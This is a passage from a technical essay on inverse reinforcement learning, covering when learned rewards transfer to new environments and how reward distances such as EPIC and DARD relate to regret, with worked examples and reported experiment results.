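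γ₁XN − X(p + γ₂N) = (γ₁ − γ₂)XN − pX

If γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, only the constant −pX remains. Otherwise a policy's total depends on how often it enters the state, and a large enough X outweighs everything else in the reward.

Potential shaping alone is harmless when only the transition probabilities change, and redistribution alone is harmless when only the discount factor changes. But with demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward could differ from the true reward by both.

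### A second expert

The theorems concern a learner with data from a single environment. Suppose instead that the learner watches two people with the same reward, one choosing when the gamble wins 50% of the time and the other when it wins 90% of the time. Both choose by a softmax rule that the learner knows, so it can infer from their choice frequencies that the gamble is worth 2 less than the safe option for the first person and 2 more for the second. Raising the probability of winning by 0.4 adds 4 to the gamble's value, so winning must be worth 10 more than losing. The gamble's advantage over the safe option is then 10p − 7 at any probability p of winning, and the learner can choose correctly whatever the odds are.

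Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a general result. They let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state, and assume that it stays the same when the environment changes. The gamble as first described breaks this assumption, because its expected reward rises from 5 to 9. We can repair it by making "won" and "lost" states of their own, in which the agent collects 10 or 0. (Discounting is negligible here.)

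This doesn't remove the ambiguity, though. A reward of 5 for gambling, and none in either outcome state, still explains the choices at even odds and still fails at 90%. It now differs from the true reward by shaping, with a potential of 10 on "won". Shaping applied to the actual outcomes would still work after the odds changed. But a reward on states and actions can include only its average over outcomes, and the learner computed that average, 5, at the old odds.

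For an agent with an entropy bonus, the reward equals α log π(a | s) plus the soft value of the current state minus the discounted expected soft value of the next one. Two experts with the same reward give two such expressions for it, which must be equal. Rearranging gives

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s')] = α log π₂(a | s) − α log π₁(a | s)

where the subscripts refer to the two experts. The learner knows the right side. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for 2n unknown soft values. The solution can never be unique, because adding a constant to every reward changes the soft values and no policy. If that is the only freedom left, the learner can compute the reward up to a constant.

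Cao and colleagues state their condition on the two environments in terms of all possible value functions, which makes it hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent rank test that a computer can run. They prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients in these equations has rank 2n − 1.

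The experts may also act in the same environment with different discount factors. The earlier two-state MDP, with a true reward of 1 for each step that begins in s2, shows how this helps identify the reward. Anchoring "stay" at zero gave a reward of 9 for moving from s1 to s2 and −9 for moving back. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, an agent in s1 moves to s2 about 71% of the time under either reward. With γ = 0.5, it moves 62% of the time under the true reward and 99% of the time under the anchored one, so a second expert with γ = 0.5 would rule out the anchored reward. The learner has to know both discount factors and that the experts share the same reward, and the shared reward may be harder to establish than the rank of a matrix.

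Two environments suffice only because the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, there are n²k rewards, but each environment still reveals only n(k − 1) numbers. Changing the transition probabilities can't reveal the n degrees of freedom due to shaping, which leaves n²k − n numbers to determine. With n = 20 states and k = 5 actions, that is 1,980 numbers at 80 per environment, so the learner would need at least 25 environments.

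Rolland and colleagues prove that when some variables evolve on their own whatever the agent does, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward even up to a constant. Examples of such variables are the weather and, for a small investor, the stock market. A farmer may hate rain, but a penalty for rain applies equally to everything the farmer could do, so it never affects a choice.

A wrong penalty for rain in the learned reward hardly matters for regret, because it leads to the same choices in every environment where nobody can influence the weather. It would matter if the new environment let the farmer move somewhere drier. Rolland and colleagues therefore also look for a weaker condition, under which a reward that explains two experts gives an optimal policy in a given third environment. For softmax agents, the idea is that any reward change that leaves both experts' behaviour the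 same must also leave behaviour in the third environment the same.

### How different must the environments be?

The rank test assumes that the learner knows both experts' exact policies, but with a finite number of recordings it can only estimate them. Suppose its estimate of the gamble's advantage may be off by 0.1 in each environment. If the odds of winning are 50% in one environment and 90% in the other, the learner would estimate the difference between winning and losing at 9.5 to 10.5. If the odds are 50% and 51%, the range would be −10 to 30, and the learner couldn't tell whether people prefer to win, although the rank is the same in both cases.

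Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the learner recovers the negative of the true reward. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with a probability of 75%. In the second, every action leads there with a probability of 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The first expert cannot influence the state, so it acts at random whatever the reward is, and the second expert has almost no influence. The negative of the true reward therefore explains the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly, although the rank test succeeds for any β above zero.

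In the third environment of the example, state 0 always leads to state 1, where the agent can choose to stay or leave. With γ = 0.9 and either starting state equally likely, an agent that maximises the true return stays in state 1 and earns 9.5 on average. An agent that maximises the learned return leaves at every opportunity and earns 5.0, the lowest possible return.

In each environment, the reward changes that behaviour can't reveal form a linear subspace. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angle between two environments' subspaces instead of the rank. With two states, and ignoring added constants, each subspace is a line. Imperfect data from one expert place the reward in a strip around that expert's line, and data from both place it where the two strips cross. If the lines are nearly parallel, the overlap is a long, thin diamond, so the learned reward can be far from the true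 one while still explaining both experts well.

With more states, there are several such angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because added constants are invisible everywhere. The second smallest, θ₂, is what matters for transfer. If each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

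ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and on the size of the problem. Here the loss is the regularised suboptimality, which includes that bonus. All else being equal, an angle of 10 degrees makes the bound about 66 times larger than an angle of 90 degrees.

I wouldn't use this bound to estimate error, because its constants are enormous. For the usual Shannon entropy with γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, it includes a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. This is again because reliable experts rarely make informative mistakes. Using Tsallis entropy instead avoids the exponential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their bounds describe the worst case, and they leave open whether better constants are possible.

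They also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward. It starts with a guess, computes a nearly optimal policy for that guess in each expert's environment, and compares how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state. It then raises the reward for state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than the policies and lowers it for those they visit less often. After many rounds, it returns the average of its guesses. With K experts, it needs on the order of K/ε̂² demonstrations from each, up to logarithmic factors. Under the bound for two experts, halving the permitted loss therefore takes four times as many demonstrations, and halving a small angle between the environments takes sixteen times as many.

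Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had two experts cross a gridworld, each with wind from a different direction. They varied the wind's strength and gave the learner between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards worked better both with wind from a third direction and in a windless grid whose controls had been reassigned.

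### Small changes and bounded rewards

With only one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can still guarantee a small loss if the new environment is close to the old one. Their bound is

ε = (2/η) × max( 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max )

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two environments and D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the term with D, which shrinks only as the environments become more alike.

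This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, whose theorems hold however small the change is, because a small change can matter if the payoffs are large enough. In the gamble, we needed payoffs of 205 and −195 to make a change of one percentage point in the odds matter. If all payoffs must lie between 0 and 10, any pair that averages 5 at even odds averages between 4.9 and 5.1 at the new odds, so the robot correctly takes the safe 7.

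The optimal policy can still change with bounded payoffs. Suppose the safe option were worth 5.05. The gamble would be worth 5.1 under the true reward but 5 under the learned reward, so a robot that optimised the learned reward would choose the safe option and lose only 0.05. The two rewards would fail the policy-invariance criterion in Skalse and Abate's theorem, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound allows for such a small loss. Their bound is the relevant result for someone who cares about regret and can defend a limit on the size of rewards.

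### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to make a reward transferable is to consider fewer rewards. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, trains a reward model alongside a policy. The model has the form

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

so that h can absorb any shaping, and g, which depends only on the state, contains the rest. After training, one keeps g and throws h away. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition on how its states connect. Cao and colleagues generalise this result.

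We can work out when it holds for a softmax expert. A change f(s) to the reward leaves the expert's policy unchanged if it equals γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Since f doesn't depend on the action, the average of Φ over next states must be the same for every action. If only constant potentials have this property, only constant changes to the reward leave the policy unchanged. In the two-state MDP, "stay" and "switch" lead to different states, so Φ must be equal in both and the condition holds. Rolland and colleagues observe that this is the same condition under which two discount factors in one environment are enough to identify a reward on states and actions.

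The gamble fails this condition. Rewards of 10 for "won", 0 for "lost" and 7 for "safe" depend only on the state, but so do rewards of 5, 5 and 7, which explain the same choices at even odds. Restricting the learner to state-only rewards therefore does not help the robot.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes how often such failures should occur when the transition matrix is unknown. It models the matrix as random and concludes that adversarial IRL can separate the reward from the shaping term with high probability. This is plausible for matrices whose entries vary freely, since a random matrix rarely has a lower rank than its shape allows. In real environments, most transitions are impossible and some parts of the state, such as the weather, don't depend on the agent, so the entries don't vary freely. A matrix can also pass the rank test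 so narrowly that passing gives a learner with finite data almost no benefit.

### Letting the learner choose

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, a learner that can choose among them should need fewer demonstrations. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh showed that a learner that can set any transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as behaviour allows, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

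The logarithm comes from repeated halving, as the gamble illustrates. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal, so that each choice reveals only which option is better. The learner offers the gamble with a 50% chance of winning and sees the safe choice, then at 75% and sees the gamble, then at 62.5%, and so on, halving the interval each time. After ten choices, it has located the point of indifference, 70%, to within a thousandth, so it knows that the safe option's reward lies about 70% of the way from losing to winning. Repeating the choice at a single probability would not reveal this.

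Experimenters can rarely choose an environment's transition probabilities freely. Amin and Singh also considered a learner restricted to a fixed list of environments and proved that repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best possible strategy.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a harder case, in which someone else chooses the tasks and may make them as difficult as possible for the learner. The learner acts on a person's behalf in one task after another. The person's reward is the sum of an unknown part that is the same in every task and a known part that is specific to each task. If the learner's policy loses more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what the learner should have done.

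Suppose the unknown part is a weighted sum of d features. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true weights w and acts as if its centre c were correct. Let ΔF be the demonstrator's expected feature totals minus the learner's. After a mistake, the demonstrator's policy is better by more than ε under the true weights but no better under the learner's. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels the known part of the reward and leaves

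(w − c) · ΔF > ε

The true weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre, and the learner can discard the other half of the ellipsoid. The smallest new ellipsoid around what remains has at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))) times the old volume. With ten features, each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. Once the ellipsoid is small enough, no point in it could cause a loss of ε, so the total number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), however many tasks there are.

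This guarantee limits regret but doesn't ensure that the learner identifies the weights. If no task depends on some combination of the weights, the learner never learns its value and doesn't need to. Because the bound doesn't restrict when mistakes happen, a learner that has performed well in a thousand tasks may still fail badly in the next. This approach therefore suits settings where a person can correct a bad decision afterwards.

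*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that picks environments from a fixed list and aims for a small loss in all of them. It assumes that the expert follows a softmax policy with a known temperature and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the learner picks an environment, observes one or more demonstrations there, and re-estimates the weights.

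To choose the environment for the next demonstration, the learner calculates how sensitive the expert's policy in each environment is to changes in the weights. Where the policy is sensitive, demonstrations provide a lot of information about the weights, but errors in the weights also cause the most loss. For every direction of change, Villin and colleagues take the ratio of this sensitivity to the information the learner has already collected. The largest ratio in an environment bounds the loss there, up to a factor shared by all environments. The environment where this bound is highest is therefore both the one where the learned reward may transfer worst and the one where another demonstration would help most.

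The calculation requires a rough estimate of the weights, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up that visits every environment in turn. After that, it always picks the environment with the largest ratio. Villin and colleagues prove that the greatest loss on the list then shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many in the 2024 bound. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate.

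For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term for reward changes that no listed environment can reveal but that matter in the new one. No amount of data from the listed environments reduces this term, however well the active learner chooses among them.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. They had each method collect 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, then measured its greatest loss over 1,000 environments it hadn't seen. In some lists, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, while in others some were similar and some were not. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

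| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments actively helped most when they differed unevenly, because visiting each in turn then wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. More surprisingly, in the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse than a policy copied from one, although a common argument for IRL is that a reward transfers better than a policy. These are worst cases over many random environments, so the order might differ for a typical change. Still, one would expect this result if the learner fills in the unidentified part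 of the reward arbitrarily and then optimises that reward.

Another test used lists of 100 random mazes, where the expert's reward came from three goal cells. Without the warm-up, active choice reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The theorems cover only the version with the warm-up, so they give no guarantee for the version without it, which performed best.

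The learner often chose mazes in which no goal could be reached. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a softmax expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. An optimal expert might also have wandered, or it might have stood still, and the learner couldn't have told whether the expert was indifferent between the cells or acting out of habit.

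## Can two reward functions be compared without training a policy?

To measure how well learned rewards transfer, Villin and colleagues planned with each reward in 1,000 unseen environments. Planning is quick in an MDP with 20 states. For a simulated robot, the evaluator has to train a policy on the learned reward by reinforcement learning and then score that policy with the true reward. This is called rollout evaluation. It is slow, and Gleave and colleagues point out that it can mislead in two ways. If training fails, the evaluator blames the learned reward even when it is right. The evaluator also misses errors in the reward that only affect places the policy doesn't visit, such as rooms B and C in the corridor.

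The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), proposed in 2020, measures the distance between the learned reward and the true one directly. It was designed to give a distance of zero whenever two rewards differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping, which leave the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities.

### Removing the shaping

EPIC starts with canonicalisation, which replaces each reward with a standard representative of all its shaped versions. The evaluator chooses one distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S' be two independent draws from the first and A a draw from the second. The canonically shaped reward is

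C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ]

Raising a state's potential lowers the reward for every step out of it and raises the reward for every step into it. The average reward for leaving a state therefore depends on its potential, and the formula uses these averages to cancel the shaping. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes the four terms as follows, where E[Φ] is the average potential.

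| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²E[Φ] − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ] + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | −γ²E[Φ] + γE[Φ] |

Everything in the right column cancels. The last row cancels only if S and S' have the same distribution, since otherwise its two averages of Φ would differ.

The two-state MDP gives a numerical example of the result. The true reward was 1 for each step that begins in s2, and the shaped version used a potential of 5 on s2 with γ = 0.9. Suppose both states are equally likely in the averages.

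| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| s2 to s1 | 1 | −4 | −0.45 |
| s2 to s2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The shaped reward averages 2.25 for a step out of s1, −1.75 for a step out of s2, and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for moving from s1 to s2 is therefore 4.5 + 0.9 × (−1.75) − 2.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.45. The anchored rewards that econometricians would choose in this MDP have the same canonical form, so the choice of anchor does not affect the canonical reward.

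The formula doesn't contain the environment's transition probabilities, so it doesn't remove S'-redistribution. EPIC therefore counts a gamble that gives a reward of 10 or 0 as different from one that gives 5 either way. This is correct for an evaluator who expects the odds to change.

### Correlation and coverage

The second step compares the two canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ, which doesn't change when we multiply either reward by a positive number or add a constant to it. The distance is

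D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards.

To compute a correlation, the evaluator must decide how much each transition counts. These weights come from the coverage distribution, which in practice is usually a sample of transitions from some policy.

In the corridor, shaping can only add the same number to every room, so the correlation alone is enough. If all three rooms count equally, (10, 6, 0) and (20, 12, 0) are at distance 0, and the tiny rewards (0.01, 0.006, 0) and (−0.01, −0.006, 0) are at distance 1. Both results are what we want, and L2 distance got both wrong. The distance between (10, 6, 0) and (10, 0, 6) depends heavily on coverage:

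| Rooms in the coverage distribution, equally weighted | Distance |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0 |
| B and C | 1 |

With only A and C, the evaluator compares (10, 0) with (10, 6). Both rewards are higher for A, and two pairs of numbers in the same order always correlate perfectly. With only B and C, the rewards are exact opposites.

The choice of distributions used for the averages also matters. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error of λ in the reward of one transition can shift the correction by up to λ(1 + γp(s))p(a)p(s'), where p is the probability of each state or action in the averages. With nine states and five actions, all equally likely, this is about 0.025λ. If the averages used only a few states, one wrong reward value could distort many canonical rewards.

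### What the distance guarantees about regret

For finite MDPs, Gleave and colleagues prove that

Regret(R̂) ≤ (16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ)) × D(R, R̂)

where ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward. K compares the coverage distribution with what the two optimal policies do, one for R and one for R̂. It is a number large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a transition with probability 0.5 at some step and the coverage distribution gives it a weight of 0.001, K must be at least 500. If the weight is zero, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

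The proof bounds regret by the reward errors along the trajectories of the two policies. Each policy's expected error is at most K/(1 − γ) times the average error over the coverage distribution, so regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times that average. The proof applies this bound to the canonical rewards, each divided by its norm. Their average error is at most 2D, so the bound becomes 4KD/(1 − γ). Returning to the original scale multiplies this by the norm of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂ because the canonical reward has four terms, each with norm at most ‖R‖₂.

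The bound holds in unseen environments, provided that K covers the optimal policies there. It can also be very loose. With nine states and five actions, there are 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 transitions. If the coverage distribution weights them equally, K can reach 405, because a policy may make its first transition with certainty. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is then 648,000. If every true reward is 1 or −1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. The bound improves on this limit only for distances below about 0.0003.

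Narrower coverage makes K smaller. If each action has only one possible outcome and the evaluator leaves out the impossible transitions, 45 transitions remain and the factor falls to 72,000. But the guarantee then no longer holds in an environment where actions sometimes have unintended outcomes. For continuous states, Gleave and colleagues assume that rewards change smoothly and replace K with a measure of how far apart the two distributions of transitions are. In both settings, the theory establishes that regret goes to zero as the distance between the reward functions does, given adequate coverage. Experiments are needed to determine whether moderate distances are informative about regret.

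### The first tests, and two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues first compared hand-written rewards on a three-by-three grid. The EPIC distance between Sparse and Dense is 0 because Dense is a scaled and shaped version of Sparse, though the two look quite different. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart. When every move succeeds, they have the same optimal policy, so rollout evaluation could not have distinguished them. When the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 along the top row to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4.

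They also built two simpler measures as baselines. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), computes the Pearson distance between the returns of a set of recorded episodes under each reward. ERC needs no canonicalisation if all episodes start in the same state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. It fails with several start states. Adding a large potential on one start state to both rewards makes every return depend mostly on where the episode began, so any two rewards look alike, or look like opposites if the potentials have opposite signs.

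The other baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches the scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward. It then divides the remaining distance by the distance that would remain if the all-zero reward replaced the first reward. Outside small MDPs, the search relies on gradient descent, which may stop before finding the closest version.

In PointMass, a task in which the agent accelerates left or right along a line, the sparse and dense rewards are again equivalent. EPIC put equivalent pairs less than 0.001 apart, while ERC gave one such pair a distance of 0.56 and NPEC gave it 0.58. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds from about 8,000 steps of experience. NPEC took over eight hours, and training policies for the same rewards would have taken over four hours and 75 million steps. ERC had one success in Hopper, a simulated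 one-legged robot, where it detected some similarity between running and backflipping in the same direction, whereas EPIC gave every such pair a distance of about 0.71.

### Learned rewards in a maze

The main test of whether EPIC predicts policy performance was PointMaze, where a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned one reward by regression on true reward values, one from preference comparisons between short trajectories, and two by adversarial IRL from an expert's demonstrations. One of the adversarial IRL rewards depended on states only, and the other on states and actions. They then trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place.

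They computed each distance with transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. The returns in the table are averages under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
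| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The rewards with small distances produced good policies in both mazes, and those with large distances produced poor ones. EPIC also ranked the four learned rewards identically under all three coverage distributions. NPEC's results varied far more with coverage. It put the state-only adversarial reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage.

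This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of only two clusters of rewards. Within the good cluster, the preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, yet the policy trained on it did better in the test maze. That policy even did better than the one trained on the true reward, which is only possible because training did not find the best policy. Rollout scores therefore depend on both the quality of the reward and how well the optimiser happened to do, as Gleave and colleagues had warned. Stronger evidence is that the distances of partly trained reward models from the true reward closely tracked the regret of policies trained on them.

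The two good rewards also learned from labels that an ordinary IRL algorithm never sees. Both IRL methods failed, although Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five runs for each. The policies that the adversarial algorithm trained alongside its rewards did fine in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did badly. The rewards were apparently adequate on the path the first policy took and wrong elsewhere.

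### A mirage behind the wall

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward, Mirage, to make all three measures fail. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. The mirage lies on the far side of the wall, away from the best route, so the expert almost never visits it and an agent acting at random rarely does.

Mirage is 0.017 from the true reward under random coverage and 0.00005 under expert coverage, closer in both cases than the best learned reward. But policies trained on it get returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the test maze, about as low as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. The distance reveals the problem only under the mixture, where it is 0.397, because the mixture often gets around the wall but then strays from the goal.

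This is consistent with the regret bound. A policy optimal for Mirage spends its time at the mirage. If one covered transition in a million lies there, K has to be close to a million, so the bound allows a very large regret even at a distance of 0.00005. But an evaluator can't calculate K without knowing where the optimal policies go, and the distance was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

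The mixture may also have succeeded partly by luck, since someone could hide another mirage in transitions the mixture doesn't visit. Gleave and colleagues accept that any black-box test, including rollout evaluation, has predictive power only for the transitions it visits. But rollout evaluation has an advantage here, because training on Mirage draws the policy towards the mirage, and the rollouts then visit the transitions where the reward is wrong.

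Even without a trap, poor coverage can make the distances useless. When the sample came from a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from about 0.03 to 0.705, the level of an unrelated reward, while the preference reward was closer, at 0.463. Gleave and colleagues say that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of their four deliberately bad distributions. Their figures show two changes, because the two adversarial rewards also swap places when the sample comes from a policy that heads for the wrong corner. They advise covering all plausible transitions broadly, without wasting weight on impossible ones.

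### Bringing in the dynamics

EPIC's canonicalisation goes against that advice. It draws S' independently of the current state, so its averages include transitions between states that may be far apart. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written formula may give a sensible reward for this transition, but a neural network trained only on real movements can return any number.

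Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'') ]

Here S' is a state the agent could reach from s in one step, and S'' is one it could reach from s' in one step. Shaping still cancels under any transition model, because each average potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, but both are close to the original transition. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

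Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. The table gives results for two learned rewards under random coverage. Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
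| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distances make two adequate reward functions look almost unrelated to the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues traced this to impossible transitions with a control experiment. When they trained the regression model on random pairs of states, including impossible pairs, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014. They had deliberately given the network inputs that make it vulnerable to impossible transitions, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

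In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two rewards in the wrong order, although the gap is small relative to the variation between runs, and DARD ranks them correctly. But a DARD distance of 0.064 corresponds to a 60% loss of return in Reacher, while a distance of 0.110 corresponds to no loss in Bouncing Balls. An evaluator can therefore use such distances to rank rewards within one task, but not to set a single threshold for all tasks.

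DARD has its own weakness when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because subtracting their average leaves little except the model's noise. This happens in PointMaze, where a single step hardly changes the distance to the goal. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD distances of 0.195 and 0.480 for a regression reward whose EPIC distances were 0.015 and 0.034. Making each step five times as long reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

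Using the dynamics also makes DARD's distances depend on the environment, unlike EPIC's. Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that is correct for every possible transition and random for every impossible one. DARD gives it a distance of 0 from the true reward, while EPIC gives it 0.642 in Bouncing Balls. DARD's distance is the right one if the robot will work in the same environment. If a new environment allows some of the previously impossible transitions, the random values will matter, and EPIC's larger distance is safer to use.

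The transition model can also hide errors. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because its training data contain so few. If the recorded transitions also contain no collisions, two rewards that disagree only about collisions could look identical. Skalse and colleagues raise further objections about S'-redistribution and the lack of a regret bound, and they developed STARC distances in response.

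### When most transitions are missing

EPIC and DARD both assume that the evaluator can ask for the reward of any transition. Sometimes the evaluator has only a log of transitions and their rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers a grid with 100 cells and four actions. The grid has 40,000 combinations of cell, action and next cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

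They trace the problem to the requirement that S and S' have the same distribution. If they don't, canonicalisation leaves a residue of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')], which is a constant and so does not by itself affect the correlation. In a sparse log, however, the average for each state is taken over a different small set of next states, so the residue varies between transitions and distorts the correlation.

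Nyanhongo and colleagues add more averages to the canonical form to reduce this residue, and call the result the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance. They tested it in seven domains, from gridworlds to StarCraft II and hospital records, and report that it outperforms EPIC and DARD when the log is sparse. They chose not to use STARC because it requires value functions, which take repeated passes over the environment to compute, much like the policy training that direct comparison is meant to avoid.

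### A distance to what?

For use outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a careful proxy for the true reward once. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward, because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality. However, someone still has to show that the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward. They also suggest clustering rewards from different methods and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at a similar answer. This agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a demonstrator model, because they may then share its errors.

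Other uses of reward distances don't require knowing the true reward. Wulfe and colleagues propose comparing a retrained reward with the version already in use, and inspecting the new one by hand if the distance is large. Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances between rewards inferred by IRL to identify which agent had produced a piece of behaviour. This works if rewards inferred from the same agent are closer together than rewards inferred from different agents.

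Researchers have kept using EPIC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) turns it into a training objective for a video-based reward model and lists several papers that used it to assess rewards. A model trained to minimise a distance needs a different test afterwards, because a low distance mainly shows that the training worked. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when true rewards are available, and treats a lower EPIC distance as a sign of a better reward model.

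*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about that last claim. It studies methods that improve a reward function over several rounds, and measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reward. The trained policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to the benchmark's. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 across MT10, a set of robot-arm tasks, and 0.08 across tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On individual tasks, it was as low as −0.4 and as high as 0.4.

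These results are compatible with the regret bound, which guarantees low regret when the distance is small but doesn't rule it out when the distance is large. A reward can differ greatly from the benchmark's and still lead a policy to learn the right behaviour, perhaps faster. The sample was also only 1,024 transitions from competent policies, and Mirage looked almost perfect under similarly narrow coverage.

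## When does a small distance guarantee small regret?

EPIC gives only an upper bound on regret, and that bound scales with the size of the reward instead of the range of returns. Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances designed to be small exactly when regret is small.

### Soundness and completeness

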